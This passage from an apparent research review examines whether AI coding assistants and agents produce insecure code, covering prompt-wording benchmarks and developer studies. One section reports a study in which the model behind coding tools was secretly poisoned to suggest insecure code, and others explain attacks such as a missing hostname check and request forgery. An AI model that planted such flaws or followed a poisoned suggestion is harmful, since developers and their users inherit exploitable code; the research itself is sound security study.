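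The security paragraph also made the applications larger. The agents chose roughly twice as many packages, which are ready-made code that an application installs. They seem to have treated some of the security measures as features to build. For 38 pairs of applications, the specifications mentioned no users, accounts or sessions. Of the 38 applications built with the security paragraph, 36 included a login or session package, compared with 17 of the 38 built without it.

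More packages brought more published security warnings, although the number per package did not rise. The extra warnings mostly concerned tools that build the packages during installation, so many may matter little once the application is running. Warnings also varied widely with the choice of package. Of the applications that used the security paragraph and needed packages of this kind, 67 included at least one that relied on those build tools, and they averaged 5.1 high-severity warnings each. The 12 that used only alternatives had none. Andročec did not assign the packages at random, but naming suitable ones in the prompt looks like a simple fix.

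These are scanner findings, not confirmed vulnerabilities. The experiment also did not include an equally long prompt on a topic other than security, so it cannot separate the effect of the security wording from that of a longer, more detailed request.

Security instructions make small programs longer too. In *CodeAssay*, Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 185 short Python tasks with and without an instruction to prioritise security. Every model wrote longer and more complex code with the instruction. On the tasks every model solved, Claude Sonnet 5's programs grew from an average of 18.0 lines to 35.9. Scanner findings did not fall consistently, but there were few to begin with, and the benchmark had no attack tests to show whether the extra lines made the programs safer. Someone still has to review those lines, which could lower c.

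### Reminders and other changes in wording

Security instructions have had less effect when agents add to existing projects. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 186 requests for features that human programmers had once implemented with a vulnerability. With a general security reminder, an agent using Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 57.0% of the requests and code that was both working and secure for 11.8%. Telling the agent the exact type of weakness to avoid raised the share that was both working and secure only to 15.1%, or about six more requests. When the agent chose the likely weaknesses itself, that share was 14.5%, but the share of working code fell to 50.0%.

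Andročec suggests that a security paragraph helps more with a new application because the agent is still choosing its basic settings, whereas in an existing project those settings are already chosen. The experiments also used different models and measures, so this is only one possible reason. Blain and Noiseux found that even for new code, security instructions lowered the share of vulnerable programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%. Their instructions mentioned integer overflow, but the rate of memory allocation flaws, many of which come from overflow, hardly changed.

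Newer models respond more strongly to requests for secure code. Sun and colleagues added one sentence asking for security best practices to their C and C++ tasks. GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate rose from 91% to 100% when the surrounding code was secure and from 42% to 68% when it was insecure. Even with the added sentence, the success rate was 32 percentage points lower with insecure surrounding code.

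Asking the agents to follow the project's structure and style, a normal request in a team, widened the gap for all five models. Warning them not to copy bugs narrowed it. But in the backend tasks, agents given the warning also gained less from secure neighbouring code than agents told to follow the existing style. The warning seems to have made them rely less on all existing code, without helping them tell good examples from bad ones.

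Deng and colleagues compared rewording the prompt with changing the model. They took 70 vulnerabilities from real vibe-coded applications, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent to build the same feature again. The baseline was a short prompt to GPT-5.6-Terra, a mid-range model. Every other setup changed one thing from that baseline, and each had 210 runs.

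| Setup | Runs that reproduced the flaw | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 54 | 25.7% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6-Luna) | 83 | 39.5% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6-Sol) | 55 | 26.2% |
| Prompt asks for production-ready code | 23 | 11.0% |
| Agent has a set of security instructions | 25 | 11.9% |
| Prompt asks for well-structured code | 48 | 22.9% |
| Prompt asks the agent to review its changes | 50 | 23.8% |
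| Detailed technical prompt | 96 | 45.7% |

Moving from the weakest model to the middle one helped about as much as adding the security instructions, but moving to the strongest model made no difference. Asking for production-ready code cut the flaws by more than half. The small differences in the table may be due to chance, because in 22% of cases the same setup gave both secure and insecure results for the same flaw.

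The detailed technical prompt did much worse than the short one. Deng and colleagues conclude from the agents' logs that the agents followed the detailed instructions more literally and used less of their own judgement about security. A developer who specifies how to build a feature without thinking about security could therefore end up with less secure code than someone who only describes what the feature should do.

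Asking in advance for a review barely helped, even though Sun and colleagues' models found most of the flaws in their code when asked about bugs afterwards. An agent asked in advance might check only that the feature works, but the two experiments differ too much to show whether this explains the different results.

### What ordinary projects provide

Many projects keep a file of standing instructions for coding agents, but few of these files contain much about security. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) cites a study of 2,303 such files in which 14.8% had any security-related content. *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (2026) found that security guidance made up about 4.4% of the coded instructions in files for Cursor. Developers may still ask for security in individual requests, which would not appear in these files.

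Some benchmark gains depend on a list of likely weaknesses or a detailed set of requirements, which many projects do not provide. A company that makes a coding agent could build such instructions in, as Yu and colleagues did with MACGEN. High repair scores similarly depend on someone asking for an audit, or on a tool that runs one automatically.

The gains on BaxBench with a plain prompt, such as GPT-5.1's improvement over GPT-4o, are more likely to carry over because they don't depend on the user asking for secure code. But BaxBench has models start from scratch, so its results apply best to new applications. In an older project with insecure code to copy, some of the improvement could disappear. Sun and colleagues' results don't show how much, because they did not test an older generation of models in the same repositories. Even the newest models they tested, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus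 5.5, wrote much less secure code when the code around it was insecure.

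## Experiments comparing developers with and without an assistant

The tests described so far did not involve developers. To include them, researchers usually give some participants a code assistant and others none, set everyone the same task and inspect the code they submit. Three early experiments of this kind had conflicting results on whether an assistant makes code less secure. In a 2026 experiment with professional developers, nobody wrote fully secure code, with or without an assistant.

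### Three early experiments

In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) had 58 students write a shopping list program in C. The program used a linked list, in which each item stores the memory address of the next. The students had two weeks to complete 11 functions that add, swap, save and print items. Half the students had an assistant that suggested short stretches of code as they typed. It ran on code-cushman-001, a fast version of OpenAI's early code model Codex. Three of the researchers then read every submission together, without knowing which group it came from, and marked each security bug they found.

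The headline result is that assisted students produced critical bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than unassisted students. The 10% is a tolerance the researchers chose in advance, as medical trials do when they test whether a new treatment's side effects stay within an acceptable margin. The measured rate of severe bugs per line of code was lower for assisted students, by 22% in functions that passed the basic tests. The study ruled out an increase of more than 10% for functions that compiled (p = 0.04) but narrowly failed to do so for functions that also passed the tests (p = 0.06).

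Other ways of counting the same bugs are less favourable to the assistant. The assisted students submitted 204 functions that compiled, compared with 139 in the other group, and those functions averaged 2.21 severe bugs each, compared with 2.09. Although the rates per function were similar, the assisted group's compiling functions contained 451 severe bugs in total, over 50% more than the other group's 290, because the assisted students completed more code.

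Codex does not seem to have written buggier code than the students. In the assisted group, students wrote 60% of the code and introduced 63% of the bugs. Codex also repeated students' mistakes, often suggesting the same error elsewhere after a student had mishandled an item's name in a way that could leave the program using freed memory. The agents in Sun and colleagues' experiment similarly copied insecure code from nearby files.

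Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) reached a more worrying result in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* Their 47 participants, two thirds of them undergraduates, had up to two hours for a set of short tasks in three programming languages. All could search the web, and 33 also had a more capable Codex model, code-davinci-002, in a separate window they could copy code from. Two raters judged whether each answer was secure. The table converts the published percentages to counts, which include secure answers that did not fully work.

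| Task | Secure with assistant (of 33) | Secure without (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a message (Python) | 7 | 6 |
| Sign a message (Python) | 1 | 3 |
| Open files only inside one folder (Python) | 4 | 4 |
| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 12 | 7 |
| Turn a number into text (C) | 7 | 2 |

On the folder task, one participant asked the assistant for a function that opens a file, then added that it must not open anything outside the folder `/safedir`. The assistant's code checked whether the path started with `/safedir`, and the participant submitted it. But a path such as `/safedir/../passwords` passes that check and still leads outside the folder, because `..` refers to the parent folder. People who solved the task securely either knew this already or found it while searching the web. Perry and colleagues suspect that people with the assistant searched less, so part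 of the harm may have come from the assistant replacing web searches.

Some of the differences were large. On the database task, 12 of the 33 assisted participants wrote code vulnerable to SQL injection, compared with one of the 14 without an assistant (p = 0.041). However, each person in the smaller group counts for seven percentage points. After Perry and colleagues adjusted for experience and for running several tests, none of the five tasks showed a significant effect, and the effect across all tasks was just short of significance (p = 0.056).

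*A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (Asare, Asokan and Nagappan, 2023) tested GitHub Copilot, a widely used commercial assistant. Each of the 25 participants, 23 of them students, wrote one C program with Copilot and one without, with up to an hour for each. The easier program signed a user in, and the harder one processed a file of transactions. Two people checked each working program for a list of weakness types and scored it by the percentage it avoided. The median score for the easier program was 81.8% both with and without Copilot. For the harder program, it was 54.2% with Copilot and 41.7% without.

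Asare and colleagues suggest that people who struggled with the harder task stopped thinking about security, while Copilot's suggestions did not become less secure. That is plausible, but Copilot may not have improved security on that task at all. Each weakness lowers the score by 8.3 points, so the average scores of 56.7 and 50.0 differ by less than one weakness per program, and the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.36).

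### Why the results disagree

Egli and Balebako attribute many of the conflicting findings on AI-written code to inconsistent methods, and these three experiments had little in common. The most important difference is probably the tasks. Most of Perry and colleagues' tasks depend on knowing one fact, such as which encryption mode is safe or what two dots mean in a path. An assistant that gets the fact wrong can mislead someone who would otherwise have looked it up. The C programs depend more on remembering many small checks, and almost everyone forgets some of them. Sandoval (2026) points out in *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?* that such a high bug rate in both groups can hide a difference between them, and that the result could be reversed for a web backend.

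Perry and colleagues' own C task seems to support this explanation, because it was the only task where the assisted group did not have a lower share of secure answers. But the assistant kept answering in languages other than C, and no participant copied any of its output directly, so the result may only mean that an assistant does little harm when people barely use its code.

The studies also used different assistants, which Asare and colleagues consider the simplest explanation, although the worst results came from the more capable of the two Codex models. How people received the code may have mattered too. Sandoval and colleagues' students saw short suggestions inside code they were already writing, while Perry and colleagues' participants could paste in a complete answer. Those participants rarely got a secure answer by pasting without changes. In the assisted group, 87% of the secure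 answers differed substantially from anything the assistant had written.

Different scoring methods could make the two studies disagree even if the code were the same. Perry and colleagues judged each answer as a whole, while Sandoval and colleagues counted bugs per line. The shopping list programs averaged more than two severe bugs per function, so nearly all of them would presumably fail if judged as a whole, and the assistant would appear to make no difference. Because the groups were so small, some of the disagreement could also be due to chance.

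### Two Java tasks for professionals

*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) studied 44 freelance developers with at least a year of Java experience. Each completed one task with Copilot, running OpenAI's GPT-4o, and another without any AI tool. The researchers varied the order of the tasks and which one came with Copilot. The developers had two hours in total, could search the web, and knew that the researchers would judge both correctness and security.

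The connection task was to write a method that opens an encrypted connection to a server using JSSE, Java's standard library for this. The mail task was to count the unread messages in a Gmail inbox using Google's version of OAuth, a protocol that lets an application use someone's account without receiving their password.

All 44 connection programs worked, and developers with Copilot finished in an average of 14 minutes, compared with 26 for those without it. Copilot made a bigger difference on the mail task, where 20 of 22 developers with it produced working code, in an average of 23 minutes, compared with 10 of 22 without it, in an average of 62 minutes. The improvement in working code was still significant after Mousavi and colleagues adjusted for the developers' backgrounds.

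Two reviewers then examined every program that worked or needed only minor changes to work, and they found at least one security mistake in each.

| Task | Mistake | Without Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | Outdated or unspecified protocol version | 19 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Connection | Accepts any certificate | 2 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| Connection | No hostname check | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
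| Mail | Application's secret in the code or an unencrypted file | Found | Found |
| Mail | Access tokens in unencrypted files | All that stored tokens | All that stored tokens |
| Mail | No `state` value to tie the reply to the user's session | All | All |
| Mail | No authentication of Google as the service provider | All | All |
| Mail | No proof that the same application started and finished the login (PKCE) | All | All |
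| Mail | Unencrypted connection | 2 | 0 |

Copilot doubled the number of working mail programs from 10 to 20, but none were fully secure. Teams rarely release code that does not work, so in practice Copilot doubled the number of insecure programs that could be released. The developers without Copilot might have produced just as many with more time.

One mistake is enough to keep a program from being "fully secure." Every program failed this test, so the overall result cannot show whether Copilot made the code better or worse. The counts of individual mistakes are more informative, and they barely differ with and without Copilot. Copilot did not make these developers' code noticeably less secure, but it also did not add the protections they had missed.

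### How an attacker uses a missing hostname check

When a program opens an encrypted connection, the server sends a *certificate*, a file in which a trusted authority confirms which hostname the server's encryption key belongs to. The program should check that a trusted authority issued the certificate and that the hostname on it is the one the program meant to reach. JSSE checks the issuer by default, but the developer has to add the hostname check. Suppose that an application without this check connects to mail.example:

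1. An attacker registers attacker.example and gets a genuine certificate for it, as any site owner can.
2. The attacker runs the Wi-Fi network in a café. When the application tries to reach mail.example, the network diverts the connection to the attacker's server.
3. The attacker's server sends its certificate for attacker.example.
4. The application confirms that a trusted authority issued the certificate. It never compares the hostnames, so it accepts the certificate.
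5. The application encrypts the user's data and sends it to the attacker, who can read it and pass it on to the real server. To the user, everything appears to work.

An ordinary functional test would connect to the real server, get a reply and pass. Like other missing protections, this one is hard to spot in a review.

JSSE's defaults affected these programs far more than Copilot did. The library checks the issuer automatically, and only three of the 44 programs lost that protection, because their developers had added code that accepts every certificate. The library leaves the hostname check to the developer, and none of the 44 programs included it. A model that added the hostname check without being asked could have the same effect as a safer default, since the developer would not need to know about the check and would have little reason to remove it.

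### What developers believed about their code

Developers who think their code is secure have little reason to check it again, so their confidence affects the catch rate. In Perry and colleagues' experiment, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. This was true of all five tasks, including the four on which the assisted group gave a smaller share of secure answers. Among people whose encryption code was insecure, the average rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it. But only two people without the assistant wrote encryption code in the lowest security category, so the 2.0 may be the average of just two ratings.

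The participants who trusted the assistant most also tended to write the least secure code. On the folder task, people with insecure answers rated the assistant's ability to write secure code 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 among people with secure answers. Only four assisted participants solved that task securely, but the same pattern appeared on every task. This pattern fits the definition of overtrust well, but it does not prove that trust caused the mistakes, because people who know more about security may both trust the assistant less and write better code.

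After each task, Mousavi and colleagues asked the developers whether they agreed that they had solved it securely. Three developers without Copilot and one with it disagreed on the connection task, as did five without Copilot and two with it on the mail task. In total, developers recognised that their code was insecure in 8 of 44 cases without Copilot and 3 of 44 with it, but Copilot's effect was not statistically significant.

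The published percentages also imply that developers agreed they had solved the task securely in 31 of 44 cases both with and without Copilot. If Copilot had any effect, it moved a few people from disagreeing to being unsure. But that difference may instead have arisen because more than half of the developers without Copilot failed to get the mail program working, which gave them reason to doubt that their solution was secure.

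In both experiments, developers overestimated the security of their code, but only Perry and colleagues found clear signs that an assistant made this worse. In Mousavi and colleagues' experiment, developers were just as likely to call their code secure when they had written it without AI, so much of their overconfidence had little to do with trust in a tool. A developer who doesn't know about hostname checks has no reason to worry that one is missing, with or without an assistant.

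Extra confidence can be justified. On Asare and colleagues' harder task, people with Copilot were generally more confident than people without it, and their code scored slightly higher.

### Few developers asked for security

Only about 1% of the prompts in Perry and colleagues' experiment mentioned security or safety, even though participants knew the tasks were related to security. Seven of the 44 developers in Mousavi and colleagues' study mentioned security to Copilot, but five of them had pasted in wording from the task description. The other two mentioned security deliberately, and both rated their knowledge of the relevant security protocol highly.

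One of these two developers told Copilot to act as a security expert and write the connection method. The code it returned contained all three of the connection mistakes in the table, including accepting any certificate, though a note said to replace that part before real use. When the developer asked for a second look at security, Copilot restored the proper certificate check. The other developer asked Copilot to review a working mail program. Copilot pointed out a real flaw and gave sensible advice, such as storing credentials in encrypted files, but the developer ended the task without changing anything.

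To test what would have happened if more people had asked, Mousavi and colleagues then reopened 38 saved conversations and asked Copilot to review the code and improve it according to security best practices. Copilot fixed 13 of 14 outdated or unspecified protocol versions and the one program that accepted any certificate. It added the missing hostname check in 42% of cases. In 45% of the remaining cases it recommended the check without adding it, and in the rest, just under a third of all cases, it did neither.

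The request helped much less with the mail programs. Copilot warned about secrets and tokens in unencrypted files, but its suggested fixes for tokens, such as hidden files and stricter file permissions, were too weak. It did not mention the missing `state` value, the missing PKCE protection or the lack of service provider authentication in any conversation. The difference between the two tasks suggests that a general request for a review works best for well-known mistakes, and that a developer would have to name the OAuth protections to get them from this model.

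This test measured how well Copilot could repair code, not how developers behave, because the researchers wrote the request and no developer had to accept the result. Newer models would probably do better, since the models in Sun and colleagues' study found most of the flaws in their own code when asked, but someone still has to request the review and accept the changes.

### Small groups and older models

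These experiments compare an assistant with no assistant. Testing whether a benchmark gain reaches developers' code would require giving one group of developers a model that scores well on security and a similar group a model that scores badly. None of the four experiments used a model newer than GPT-4o, so they provide little evidence on whether GPT-5.1's improvement on BaxBench would carry over to code that developers write with its help. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) made the closest comparison and found no significant difference in security between the paid and free versions of Google's Gemini among 159 developers.

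The groups are also too small to detect anything but large effects. Suppose the share of developers' programs with vulnerabilities fell from 54% to 21%, as it did for working BaxBench programs between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. By the standard formula, an experiment would need about 33 people with working code in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. Mousavi and colleagues had 22 people per group on each task. If developers already caught some of the older model's flaws, the difference in their final code would be smaller and the experiment would need even more people.

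Checking only the code that works can also bias the comparison, because an assistant changes whose code works. Egli and Balebako recommend testing whether code works before judging its security. In Mousavi and colleagues' experiment, more experienced programmers were more likely to get the mail program working, and Copilot doubled the number of people who did. Comparing only working programs would therefore compare a small, probably more skilled group without Copilot to nearly everyone with it, which could make Copilot look worse than it is. This did not affect the experiment's main result, because every program failed on security, but it could affect an experiment with a better model. Experiments can avoid the problem by reporting how many of the people who started produced code that was both working and secure.

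The participants and conditions also differ from ordinary work, in ways that could make the code either less or more secure. Students may know less about security than the developers who maintain a company's login page. Mousavi and colleagues told their developers that security counted, because an earlier password-storage study had found that freelancers needed to be asked for it explicitly. Normal feature requests often don't ask for it. Their developers had two hours and nothing at stake. None of the four experiments included a colleague's review, an automated scan before release or an attacker, so they measure only the code author's share of the catch rate.

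All four experiments also tested code assistants rather than coding agents. Developers who use an agent may do less of the editing that produced most of the secure answers in Perry and colleagues' assisted group.

### Following the code to the next developer

A single session also cannot show what happens when somebody else has to work on the code. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested this, although they measured how easy the code was to maintain rather than how secure it was. They recruited 151 people, 95% of them professional developers, to work on a deliberately messy Java web application for finding recipes. In the first phase, developers added a filter for total cooking time, some with AI assistants and some without. In the second, new developers received these programs at random and added a filter for cost per serving without using AI.

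The new developers took a median of 136 minutes to extend AI-assisted code and 173 minutes to extend code written without AI. The times varied so much that this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56). The two sets of finished programs also had nearly identical automated scores for code quality. The experiment found no sign that AI-assisted code was harder to extend, but it ran in late 2024, before coding agents were common.

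A security version could randomly assign the first developers an older or a newer model and ask them to build a login page. New developers would then add a password reset, using whatever tools they normally use. Running the same exploits after each phase would show whether the better model's advantage remained after someone else changed the code. It would also show whether the new developers repaired old flaws or copied them into the new feature.

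The first phase would need one change from Borg and colleagues' design: randomly assigning participants to work with or without an AI assistant. Borg and colleagues let only people who preferred assistants use them, partly so that participants would follow the rules, and those people had less Java experience on average. They adjusted for this in their analysis, but random assignment would be more reliable.

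Recruitment would be the hardest part. Borg and colleagues calculated that they needed 128 people in the second phase to detect a medium-sized effect, but only 75 of the 449 people who signed up for the experiment completed that phase. Checking the code could be easier than in the earlier experiments. If every participant builds the same login page to the same specification, researchers can write a set of exploits once and run it on every version. Sandoval and colleagues spent 66 person-hours on their manual audit, and Asare and colleagues had to check programs by hand because the static analyser CodeQL missed every vulnerability in their trial samples.

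## Experiments that change the assistant itself

To measure the benefit of a safer model, an experiment has to compare two assistants rather than compare one assistant with none. Suppose that developers submit vulnerable code on 40% of tasks when they work alone, 50% with an older assistant and 35% with a newer one. A trial comparing the older assistant with no assistant would suggest that assistants make code less secure, and the same trial of the newer one would suggest the opposite. Neither would measure the 15-point gain from replacing the older assistant with the newer one. Subtracting one result from the other would give that gain only if both trials used the same tasks, similar developers and the same scoring. The studies by Perry and colleagues and by Mousavi and colleagues, for example, differed on all three.

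Researchers would also need to know how secure each model's code is before a developer edits it. If the older model's own code were vulnerable on 60% of those tasks and the newer model's on 30%, a 15-point drop in the developers' rate would mean that half of the 30-point improvement carried over to their code.

Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) used this design in *The RealHumanEval* to study programmers' speed, but did not measure security. They gave 243 programmers, most of them students, either no model or one of seven models of differing ability. The larger of two CodeLlama chat models scored 19% higher than the smaller on a standard coding benchmark, and people using it finished tasks 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than the larger CodeLlama model, but people using it were only 8.3% faster, a difference that could be due to chance. A large gain on a benchmark can therefore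 bring only a small gain in users' speed.

### Free and paid versions of Gemini

The closest security experiment is *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, in which Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) recruited developers through the freelance platform Upwork. The developers had two days to complete a small web application, built with the Python framework Flask, where people keep a list of links to their websites. They wrote the functions for registering, logging in, adding links and deleting them. One group worked without AI, another used the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third used the paid version, which ran on a different model. The researchers asked everyone to pay attention to security.

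Two reviewers checked each program for five common weaknesses and gave it a point for each one it avoided. They scored only programs that worked.

| Group | Finished the study | Followed the AI rules | Submitted working code | Mean score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60 | 53 | 47 | 1.81 |
| Free Gemini | 67 | 53 | 41 | 2.07 |
| Paid Gemini | 62 | 53 | 50 | 2.26 |

Even with paid Gemini, the average program had more than half of the weaknesses. After adjusting for experience, workload and the number of comparisons, Jost and colleagues found no significant difference between paid Gemini and no AI (p = 0.065) or between the free and paid versions (p = 0.68). They suggest that developers may not need the paid version if the free one offers comparable security.

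However, the experiment does not show that the free and paid versions of Gemini are comparable. The published averages and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval for the paid version's advantage of roughly −0.2 to +0.6 points. The free version could be slightly better, or the paid version could prevent about one extra weakness in every two programs. The researchers had planned for enough participants to detect a medium-sized effect, here a gap of about 0.6 points between the best and worst groups, but they then had to exclude some participants from the analysis. The comparison of paid Gemini with no AI is also close to the usual significance threshold, so its result depends on the correction for multiple comparisons. Without the correction, p is 0.025.

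The exclusions may have hidden part of paid Gemini's advantage. Jost and colleagues removed 30 people who had broken the rules about which AI tools to use, 14 of them from the free group. They then left out 21 programs that did not work, 12 of them from the free group, so the scores cover 81% of the people who finished the study with paid Gemini but only 61% of those with free Gemini. If weaker programmers were more likely to submit broken code, excluding that code made free Gemini look better than it was.

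If broken programs score zero, the averages for the 53 people in each group become 1.60 with no AI, 1.60 with free Gemini and 2.13 with paid Gemini. The gap between the two Gemini versions grows from 0.19 points to 0.53. This scoring combines security with functionality, as a secure-pass rate does. Much of the paid version's advantage may have come from helping people finish their programs.

Nobody scored either version of Gemini on its own on the same tasks. The paid version may have been better at programming without writing safer code, in which case developers had little security to gain from using it. Without those scores, even a clear difference between the groups would not have shown how much of a model's security improvement remains in the code developers write with it.

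Programming experience did predict security, but the paper is inconsistent about how strongly. One standard deviation of extra experience, or about five years, raises the odds of avoiding a weakness by 43% according to the text but by 23% according to the regression table. Both figures are statistically significant, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

Security experience did not clearly help. Developers without security experience averaged 1.80 points with no AI and 2.68 with paid Gemini, while those with experience averaged 1.81 and 2.00. A better assistant may help developers without security experience more, but each of these groups had only 19 to 31 people.

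Developers in all three groups rated the security of their own programs about the same, averaging 5.23 out of seven with no AI, 5.41 with free Gemini and 5.48 with paid Gemini. Average trust in Gemini's security was slightly lower in the paid group than in the free group, although one participant reasoned that "it is their paid version, so it must generate good code, right?"

### Passwords improved, but forged requests did not

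The overall scores hide large differences between the five weaknesses. The table gives the share of working programs with each one.

| Weakness | What can go wrong | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | Someone who steals the database can read or easily crack the passwords | 40.4% | 17.1% | 20% |
| SQL injection | A visitor's text changes a database command | 21% | 7% | 14% |
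| Cross-site scripting | A visitor's text runs as code in someone else's browser | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Cross-site request forgery | Another website sends requests in a logged-in user's name | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Improper input validation | The program accepts data that breaks its own rules | 83% | 90% | 78% |

The clearest improvement was in password storage, which was insecure in 19 of 47 programs written without AI (40%) and 17 of 91 written with either version of Gemini (19%). A simple test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.01, which is borderline after correcting for testing five weaknesses. The fall in SQL injection is less certain because only 20 programs across all three groups were vulnerable to it.

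The paid version did no better than the free one on either of these weaknesses. Its higher overall score came from cross-site scripting and input validation, where the free group did slightly worse than the group without AI. With about 45 programs per group, some of these differences are probably noise.

To see why request forgery might be harder to fix, suppose a user logs in to the link application and then visits an attacker's website. A hidden form on that site sends a request to delete one of the user's links. The browser attaches the user's session cookie, so the application treats the request as genuine. The usual defence is to put a secret value that the attacker's site cannot read in each of the application's own forms, and to reject any request without it.

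A developer who asks for a registration function can get proper password hashing as part of the answer. Protection against forged requests involves both the forms and the code that receives them, so a developer who asks for one function can easily leave it out. Applications work normally without this protection, as they do without the hostname check that every developer in Mousavi's experiment missed.

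The developers also thought about some weaknesses far more than others. In the survey afterwards, 19 mentioned guarding against SQL injection, but only four mentioned request forgery and two mentioned cross-site scripting. Gemini did not always add protections by default. One participant reported that the first registration code Gemini wrote would have stored passwords as plain text. Part of the improvement in password storage may therefore have come from developers who knew what to ask for.

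Developers who know about a risk may not ask for protection against it. *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 15 professional developers about security, then observed them coding with Gemini 2.5 Pro. None included a security requirement in their first prompt, not even those who had just described the relevant vulnerability in the interview.

### When the assistant suggests insecure code

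An older experiment instead made the assistant less secure. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023), Oh, Lee and colleagues had 30 professional developers complete three short Python tasks. Ten used a tool that completed code as they typed, ten used a tool that wrote whole snippets from a description, and ten had no AI tool. The researchers had altered the model behind both tools so that it suggested insecure code for these tasks, and they did not tell the developers.

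The tasks were to encrypt social security numbers, fetch student records from a database, and look up a website's network address by running a system command. The table shows how many developers submitted each flaw and, in brackets, how many of them got it from the tool's suggestion.

| Flaw in the submitted code | Completion tool | Snippet tool | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key written into the code | 8 of 10 (4) | 10 of 10 (9) | 4 of 9 |
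| Weak encryption mode | 3 of 10 (3) | 8 of 10 (8) | 1 of 9 |
| SQL injection | 8 of 10 (3) | 9 of 10 (9) | 9 of 10 |
| Visitor can run system commands | 5 of 10 (3) | 7 of 10 (7) | 2 of 10 |

With ten developers in each group and four possible flaws, the snippet tool passed on a flaw in 33 of 40 cases and the completion tool in 13 of 40. Developers with the snippet tool usually skimmed its code, checked that it worked and submitted it. Those with the completion tool tended to search the web first. If they pasted in a full example, the tool had nothing to complete, and if they retyped one, they already knew what they wanted and often ignored the tool's suggestions.

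This result is the opposite of what one would expect from developers' stated trust in these tools. In a separate survey of 238 people, mostly students, 50.8% said they often or always trusted code from completion tools, compared with 12.2% for tools that write whole snippets. Developers may rely most on a tool when it gives them something complete to submit, regardless of how much they trust it in general.

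Security specialists did not reliably catch the bad suggestions. None of the eight who had a tool used a secure encryption key. One chose a secure encryption mode but then accepted the tool's weak mode while trying to fix an unrelated error.

The results for the group without a tool depended heavily on the task. Nine of the ten wrote database code open to SQL injection, so a bad assistant could hardly have raised that rate. On the system command task, eight of the ten wrote safe code. Oh and colleagues found that these eight had simply left a library setting at its safe default. The altered tools suggested changing that setting.

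Oh and colleagues may have undercounted the flaws in the system command task. They counted one program as secure even though it kept the unsafe setting and blocked only two special characters. An attacker could probably still add a command by using another character, such as a semicolon.

The experiment provides limited evidence about ordinary assistants. Both tools were altered, so no group shows what developers would have submitted with the original model. The developers had little time and no stake in the result. An assistant that always suggests the same flaw is also an extreme case.

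### Would a safer suggestion get through as easily?

If developers submit bad suggestions with little checking, they might submit good ones just as readily, so nearly all of a safer model's benefit could reach the code they submit. Developers avoided the suggested flaw in at most seven of the snippet tool's 40 chances, which makes the catch rate c about 0.18. If c stayed there, the formula for what ships implies that a new model that halved w from 0.50 to 0.25 would cut the share of vulnerable submissions from 41% to about 21%.

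By the same reasoning, careful developers have less to gain. If they caught 80% of flaws, the same improvement would cut vulnerable submissions only from 10% to 5%, because they would already have fixed most of the flaws the better model avoids.

However, some of the benefit may be lost because safeguards can cause errors, and developers may remove them to get the program working. Insecure shortcuts seldom cause such errors. One developer with the snippet tool tried to generate a random encryption key, ran into errors and went back to the tool's fixed key as time ran out. The specialist who switched to a weak encryption mode was also trying to fix an error. A model could reduce this problem by writing safeguards that work the first time.

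Developers might also check less if they had a safer model, which would lower c. An improvement in the model matters only if developers use its code. Short completions passed on far fewer flaws than whole snippets, so they might also pass on fewer safeguards. Coding agents write even more of the program, so they might pass on more of both.

How much a safer assistant could help also depends on the task. On the database task, nine of ten developers wrote vulnerable code on their own, so an assistant that always built commands safely could help a great deal. It would help less on the system command task, where a safe default already protected most developers.

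*HiLDe* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) gives some direct evidence that changing the assistant can reduce vulnerabilities. It tests an assistant, also called HiLDe, that highlights places where the model could have made an importantly different choice, lists the alternatives and explains how they differ. Eighteen people, mostly students, completed two tasks with HiLDe and two with an ordinary assistant that used the same model. They were not told to focus on security. Their code averaged 2.67 vulnerabilities with HiLDe and 3.89 with the ordinary assistant (p = 0.01).

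Password storage again depended heavily on what the assistant offered. Every program written with the ordinary assistant stored passwords insecurely, because the assistant suggested only a fast hash, which makes passwords easier to guess. HiLDe also listed stronger methods, and some people chose them. On a task adapted from Perry and colleagues' folder exercise, people often chose HiLDe's better way of checking a path, but none chose the function that also follows shortcuts to other folders, so their programs remained vulnerable to an attack using such a shortcut.

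HiLDe worked partly by making people stop and think. They took an average of 76 seconds to accept a suggestion with HiLDe and 36 seconds with the ordinary assistant, and they made 30 of the experiment's 42 deliberate security repairs while using HiLDe. A model that simply wrote safer code would not prompt that extra thought. The experiment shows that developers will often choose a safer option when they can see it and understand why it is safer, but it does not test the effect of improving the model itself.

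A limited search of research papers found no trial that gave some developers a model trained for security and others the same model without that training. *SecureVibe* (2026) trains coding agents to plan and test for security needs that the request leaves out, and evaluates them on four benchmarks. A trial with people looks feasible, since *CodeA11y* (2025) ran a similar one for accessibility (making software usable by people with disabilities). It had 20 people build web interfaces with both standard GitHub Copilot and a version adapted to encourage accessible code.

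### Using a sudden change of model

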